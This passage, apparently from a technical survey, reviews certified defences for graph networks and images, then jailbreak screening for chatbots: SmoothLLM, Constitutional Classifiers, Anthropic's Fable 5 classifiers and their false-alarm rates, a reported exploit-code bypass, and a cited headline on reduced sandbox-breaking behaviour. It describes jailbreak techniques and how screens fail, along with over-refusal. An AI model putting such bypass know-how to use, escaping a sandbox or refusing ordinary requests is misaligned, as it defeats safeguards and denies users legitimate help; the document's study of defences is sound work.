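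On PubMed, SimAug's certified accuracy was 80.0 per cent for every number of added edges up to 20, the same as its clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much the cleaned graph still depends on the real edges. As with KCES, the features may account for much of this result, because they are enough for high accuracy on PubMed even without edges. They are much less informative on Cora, so the result on the closely related Cora-ML is more convincing. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that SimAug depends on informative features.

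Lai and colleagues report even higher certified accuracy with a filter that discards low-confidence votes, but the proof for the filter has a gap. It puts the winning class's share of the remaining votes into a formula that holds only for shares of all the votes. Suppose the filter keeps 1,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture, and 999 of those vote for one class and one votes for another. With noise of 0.5, and ignoring sampling error, the formula gives a radius of 1.55. But an attack could turn some of the 9,000 discarded copies into confident votes for the other class. Using shares of all 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.61. SimAug's results in the table don't use the filter.

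### Splitting the graph instead of adding noise

GNNCert (2024) certifies predictions without randomness. It uses a fixed rule to assign every possible edge to one of, say, 20 groups, then classifies the node once with each group's edges. A false edge appears in only one group, so it can change only one vote and reduce the winning class's lead by at most two.

In Lai and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, GNNCert had a clean accuracy of 68.3 per cent and a certified accuracy of 65.1 per cent against seven added or deleted edges. At ten edges, certified accuracy fell to 5.7 per cent, because ten changed votes out of 20 turn even a unanimous result into a tie. SimAug raised clean accuracy to 77.0 per cent and certified accuracy at seven edges to 74.2 per cent. Predicting the whole test set took 0.02 seconds without SimAug and 0.07 seconds with it. The guarantee has no sampling error.

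The approach also scales well to large graphs. AGNNCert, a 2025 extension, classified products in an Amazon graph of 2.4 million nodes with a clean accuracy of 84.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 83.0 per cent against 30 changed edges. The test run took about two and a half minutes.

### Exact verification

When smoothing fails to certify an answer, an attack may or may not exist. Exact verification determines whether one exists for the original model. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNEV, a tool that translates the network and the attacker's options into constraints for a solver. A yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker changes a given edge, and other variables represent the values at each node. Another constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted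 one. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no attack within the budget can work. If it finds a solution, the solution shows which changes could change the prediction.

The solver is faster if GNNEV can narrow the range of each number in advance. Suppose a node averages three neighbours whose values lie between 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 3 and 5. The attacker may make one change, either removing one of the last two neighbours or adding a new one with a value between −3 and 4 or between −2 and 2. A crude calculation that ignores the limit of one change gives a lowest possible mean of −1.67. The true minimum is (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5, which occurs when the attacker adds a neighbour with the value −3 and the others are at their lowest.

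GNNEV also avoids solving the whole problem when it can. It starts with the last layer's constraints and uses only the calculated ranges for everything before it. If even this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, GNNEV adds the previous layer, which brings in more distant nodes, and tries again.

Liu and colleagues verified networks with three layers and allowed 300 seconds per prediction on one processor core. For networks that sum over neighbours, with up to two deleted edges, GNNEV resolved every case on Cora within 40 seconds and every case on CiteSeer within 120 seconds. Networks that take the maximum over neighbours were noticeably harder to verify at five deletions. Smoothing certified about half of Cora-ML's test nodes against 20 deletions, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed model and has a small chance of being wrong.

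The running time grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker might change. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so Liu and colleagues let the attacker add edges only from a small sample of these pairs. The result is exact for that sample but does not cover other pairs.

Exact verification doesn't protect a model, but it can reveal weaknesses before anyone uses the model. GNNEV was applied to a network that averages over neighbours, on a set of Amazon accounts. It showed that altering only the length of the username, which a fraudster can easily do, could change the predictions for 29.1 per cent of nodes, even with the length kept within a range of 1 to 10.

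### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Bojchevski and colleagues counted all certified nodes, whether classified correctly or not, so their certified shares are not accuracies. The two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the GCN with 14.0 per cent accuracy.

The guarantee also covers only one class of attack. A certificate for edges does not cover altered features unless the method adds noise to both. The certificate assumes a fixed model, so it does not cover poisoning of the training data. For images, a certificate based on Euclidean distance is almost useless against a patch. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels contains 4,800 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 35, far outside a certified radius of 0.64. Patch defences therefore base their certificates on masks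 or narrow views of the picture.

A certificate covers only attacks within its budget. If the budget is 20 added edges, an attack that adds 21 may fail or succeed, and only an attack test can give some evidence of which. A certificate can also be invalid because it is based on random samples. If the allowed error is 1 in 1,000 for each input, a service that certifies a million inputs may issue up to about 1,000 invalid certificates.

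Finally, Lai and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is so close that chance could explain the lead. With 10,000 votes split between two classes, this happens when the lead is below about 330. An abstention counts as a failure in certified accuracy, but the user still needs an answer, perhaps from a person. An attacker who pushes inputs beyond their certified radius could also try to cause abstentions.

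### Diffusion purification

Purification uses noise differently. It adds noise to the picture once, removes it with a generative model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The generative model is a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the picture keeps 95 per cent of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel by at most 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as large and should drown out the attacker's pattern. The diffusion model then reconstructs a plausible clean picture. Too little noise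 leaves the attack in place, while too much erases the object.

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known version of diffusion purification, in 2022. It doesn't require retraining the classifier or depend on a particular attack. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with DiffPure had an accuracy of about 89 per cent on clean images and about 71 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer had an accuracy of about 74 per cent on clean images and about 43 per cent under attack at 4/255. Purification took on the order of ten seconds per image because the diffusion model has to run about a hundred times in a row, which makes it too slow for most uses that need an immediate answer.

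DiffPure uses randomness and a long chain of computations, both of which Athalye and colleagues had linked to gradient masking. Storing the whole chain takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this approximation had made the attack too weak. They computed gradients through a shortened version of the chain, averaged them over many random draws, and reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack to about 47 per cent. DiffAttack, published the same year by Kang, Song and Li, lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks.

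Purification still helps a great deal, since an undefended network has almost no accuracy left at these attack budgets. But its original results were only an upper bound on robustness. When testers attacked the purification step properly, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was a third lower than reported.

### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing restores the certificate by taking a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the input. A denoiser removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier, so the radius formula applies unchanged. The classifier doesn't need training on noisy inputs, so the method suits models that developers can't retrain.

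Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced these with a ready-made diffusion model in 2023. They pick the diffusion step whose noise matches the smoothing noise,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

in the diffusion model's own brightness units, and then denoise in a single step instead of a hundred. With a large vision transformer as the classifier, they certified 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This doesn't mean that the method is more robust than DiffPure, because a change of that length, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each number by only about 0.3/255.

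Lai and colleagues compared the diffusion version with other forms of smoothing on CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 0.25. CAT-RS is a training method that adjusts the objective for each image according to the model's confidence. Accuracies are percentages, and times are hours for the whole experiment.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
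| Training on noisy pictures | 75.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 26.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| CAT-RS | 71.1 | 62.7 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 86.2 | 69.5 | 55.4 | 40.7 | none | 94.6 |

The denoiser gives the highest clean accuracy and the best protection against small changes, but testing takes 47 times as long. CAT-RS certifies more images at the two larger radii, and almost all of its extra computation happens during training. A developer who can retrain the model and expects to make many predictions therefore has good reason to prefer CAT-RS, unless clean accuracy matters most.

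### Noise inside a graph network

Adding noise inside the network and running it only once takes much less computation. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) presents NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise to the values computed in one layer of a graph network. The only extra work is drawing random numbers.

NoisyGNN has no certificate of its own. For a GCN with two layers, Ennadir and colleagues derive a limit on how much an edge attack of size $\epsilon$ can change the distribution of the noisy outputs:

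$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\big(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert\,\epsilon\big)^2}{\beta}$$

Here $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are the learned matrices, $X$ holds the features and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Doubling $\beta$ halves the limit. But a network that outputs almost pure noise would also satisfy the limit, since an attack would hardly change its output distribution. The limit doesn't show whether a particular prediction will stay the same, which a certificate has to establish.

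Their tests used Metattack, PGD and a simpler attack called DICE. The table shows the accuracy of GCNs, in per cent, on clean graphs and after an attack changed 10 per cent of the edges.

| Graph and attack | GNNGuard | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | NoisyGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 77.5 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| Cora, Metattack | 74.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
| Cora, PGD | 69.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
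| PubMed, clean | 84.5 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| PubMed, Metattack | 84.1 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| PubMed, PGD | 70.7 | 64.7 | 67.5 | 65.2 |

NoisyGNN matches or exceeds the clean accuracy of the three filters, and it resists attacks well on Cora. On PubMed under Metattack, its accuracy is almost 11 points below GNNGuard's. Ennadir and colleagues don't describe any attack that averages over the noise, the standard way to defeat a random defence, so NoisyGNN could be less accurate against an attacker who knows about the defence.

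Unlike most graph defences, NoisyGNN has also been tested against altered features. On ogbn-arxiv, its accuracy fell only from 66.9 to 64.9 per cent when PGD changed the features. It can also be combined with an edge filter. When Metattack changed 25 per cent of Cora's edges, adding noise raised accuracy from 69.5 to 72.4 per cent for a GCN with GNNGuard, and from 66.7 to 69.6 per cent for Jaccard-GCN.

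## Screening prompts for large language models

The attention models most people use are chatbots built on large language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and security researchers call a prompt that gets around this training a *jailbreak*. Too many prompts do get around it, so developers add layers that screen the prompt, the answer or both.

Testers evaluate such a screen by counting the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it refuses, since classification accuracy is a poor measure. They need both counts because a screen can avoid one of these errors entirely by refusing every request or none. Most screens score each request and block those above a threshold, so moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other.

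### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to chatbots. They designed the defence for *adversarial suffixes*, meaningless-looking strings like those used against ProAttention. GCG, the best-known algorithm for finding them, uses about 256,000 model queries to produce one suffix. Its suffixes worked 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2, but they tend to stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM exploits this in three steps:

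1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change $q$ per cent of the characters in each at random.
2. Run the model on every copy, and let an automatic judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

If a single altered copy gets a harmless answer with probability $\alpha$, the vote comes out harmless with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

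With $\alpha$ at 0.8, going from one copy to ten raises the protection from 80 to 99.4 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the same change lowers it from 30 to 15 per cent. The vote follows the majority of copies, so it helps only against attacks that random typos usually break.

Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Their guarantee holds only for suffixes with this property, which a defender can't check for an attack nobody has seen. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

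GCG's success rate fell below 1 per cent on both models with more than six copies and random character swaps. With two copies and 10 per cent of characters swapped, it was 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and 3.1 per cent on Llama 2. The Vicuna figure is puzzling, because Robey and colleagues also report that changing 10 per cent of a suffix can reduce the success rate below 1 per cent for a single copy. A harmful majority of two requires both copies to be jailbroken, which can't happen more often than one copy being jailbroken.

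The typos SmoothLLM adds to prompts are less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. A simpler filter that rejects improbable-looking text also stopped nearly all GCG attacks, so SmoothLLM's advantage was mainly against PAIR. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60 per cent, and the filter reduced it by 32 per cent.

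Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the original. However, they computed it on a smooth stand-in for the defence, and ProAttention's protection of Vicuna mostly disappeared when an attack targeted the defended model itself.

Running ten copies of a prompt adds nine model calls, even when the prompt is harmless, and the user sees no output until the vote is over. Altering the text also lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and instead changes the copies in ways that preserve their meaning.

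Robey and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to answer the original prompt instead of returning an answer to an altered copy when the vote comes out harmless. They report that this restored ordinary performance without weakening the defence. But as described, the model would answer the attacker's intact prompt whenever the altered copies had neutralised the attack, so the description probably omits a step.

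### Constitutional Classifiers: screens trained from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate language models as screens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what the screen should allow and block. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not.

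A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then produces more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The classifiers also train on harmless text from contractors to learn what not to block. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

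One classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. A second checks the answer as the model generates it, estimating after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, generation stops. Users can therefore read the answer as it is generated, which they can't do with SmoothLLM because of its vote.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Of the 405 people they invited, 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with one method. One report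 seemed to succeed, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller, better-calibrated classifiers with a narrower constitution that covered only chemical weapons. These blocked more than 95 per cent of automatically generated jailbreaks, including types absent from the training data, whereas the model alone blocked 14 per cent. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation.

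So the screen that withstood the paid attackers and the screen with few false alarms were different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, the resulting screen wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic. The 0.38 per cent figure is also based on 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### A cheaper version with two stages

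Further testing found attacks that a screen can recognise only by reading the prompt and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier* that does this. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the pair it replaced, so they looked for a way to use it less often.

They found it in the numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing. A *linear probe* multiplies these internal values $h_t$ at token $t$ by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

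$$p_t = \sigma(w\cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token could trigger such a simple probe, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, because a harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences, which ordinary training would teach the probe to score as partly harmful.

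In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the exchange classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make partly different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone. The system can also tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because an alarm at this stage only triggers a check by the classifier.

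Paid attackers tested four versions with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single method got at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computation, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
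| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest version clearly needs much less computation. If the first generation still added about 23.7 per cent, the newest adds less than 1 per cent. The gain in robustness is much less certain. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and testers used a partly new set of questions for the last two.

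Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. The fairer comparison is with their own rebuilt first generation, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. Two of the other versions had lower refusal rates than the newest one.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers in stages, using automated tools and much effort. Successful attacks may still make the model's answers worse. Two that beat the first generation lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2 per cent, one to 32.3 per cent and the other to 49 per cent.

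### What false alarms cost

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals blocks many legitimate requests on a busy service. If a screen wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of ten million requests, it blocks 50,000. At 0.05 per cent, it blocks 5,000.

If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the screen stops 95 per cent of those, then at the higher false-refusal rate it refuses about 530 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops.

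Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for other traffic, so chemists may find a service unusable even when the average is near zero.

A layer that only reports suspicious conversations can tolerate more false positives than one that blocks them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its own answers. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most serious ones. If the layer blocked requests, that rate would mean 100,000 mistaken refusals in ten million harmless requests, but here the false positives only add to a queue for review. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so the 78 per cent figure measures agreement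 between the two systems.

### Results from deployment in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Requests they flag go to a weaker model, so a false alarm usually gets the user a poorer answer instead of none. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. An attack that gets only slightly past this "safety margin" therefore reaches material that poses little danger.

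Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model. Tech Jacks Solutions gives Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered it. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request may be much lower. If each request independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of an alarm, about 5 per cent of sessions with 20 requests would have at least one.

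Anthropic had also planned not to tell users when it weakened answers about developing advanced AI models. After protests, it made these interventions visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm is worse than an open one because the user doesn't know to rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, but false alarms later became rarer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution in August, listing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85 per cent. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent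 fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop in blocks doesn't prove this, since a laxer screen would also block less.

The screen first failed publicly within days of launch, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Because the classifier was built to stop that technique, its success rate is little evidence of how well it would block new attacks.

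Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It has since drafted a five-level severity scale with other companies. Anthropic says the scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, but the company that owns the model has an interest in low scores.

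There is little independent evidence. According to a company statement in ITPro, more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks before launch produced no universal jailbreak, and outside testing organisations found none either. Anthropic also says, without giving figures, that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a jailbreak in its first round of tests, according to a summary of critics' views in Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, which also gives no figures for this claim.

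### The argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that every finite set of guardrails leaves some adversarial prompt that gets past it. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics:

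1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer without changing what it asks for.
2. Pick a number $n$. Only finitely many computer programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore too complex for any program that short to print.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this of some particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which it found a valid proof.
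4. This program consists of a fixed part plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, which is only 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large $n$ the program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find such a proof.

The four steps don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The truths that the checker can't prove are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a screen can block a prompt without computing that length. A screen that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion, since it is finite and no prompt gets past it.

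An impossibility result must therefore also require the screen to let harmless requests through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes this condition. It considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run on a computer, and proves that no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and no others. It also proves that any finite blacklist misses some dangerous programs. A guardrail could still block every dangerous program if it also blocked some harmless ones, and Anthropic's safety margin relies on this trade-off.

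Vassilev's practical point, that no developer can test every possible prompt, doesn't depend on the proof. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of just 100 tokens, and real models accept far longer ones.

Screens can still be useful despite this argument. Vassilev notes that the argument provides no method for finding a prompt that works, and it includes no estimate of how many such prompts exist or how long the search would take. A screen that stops 95 per cent of attacks is still much better than training that stops 14 per cent. Certificates are also still possible if they cover only a stated budget, though a prompt has no natural budget comparable to a number of edges or the size of a patch.

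The argument does count against installing a screen once and leaving it alone. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails with what they find, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can afford. Bounty programmes give a rough idea of that cost, but only up to the size of the prize. Anthropic's highest prize was $35,000, and a government that wanted a jailbreak could spend far more.
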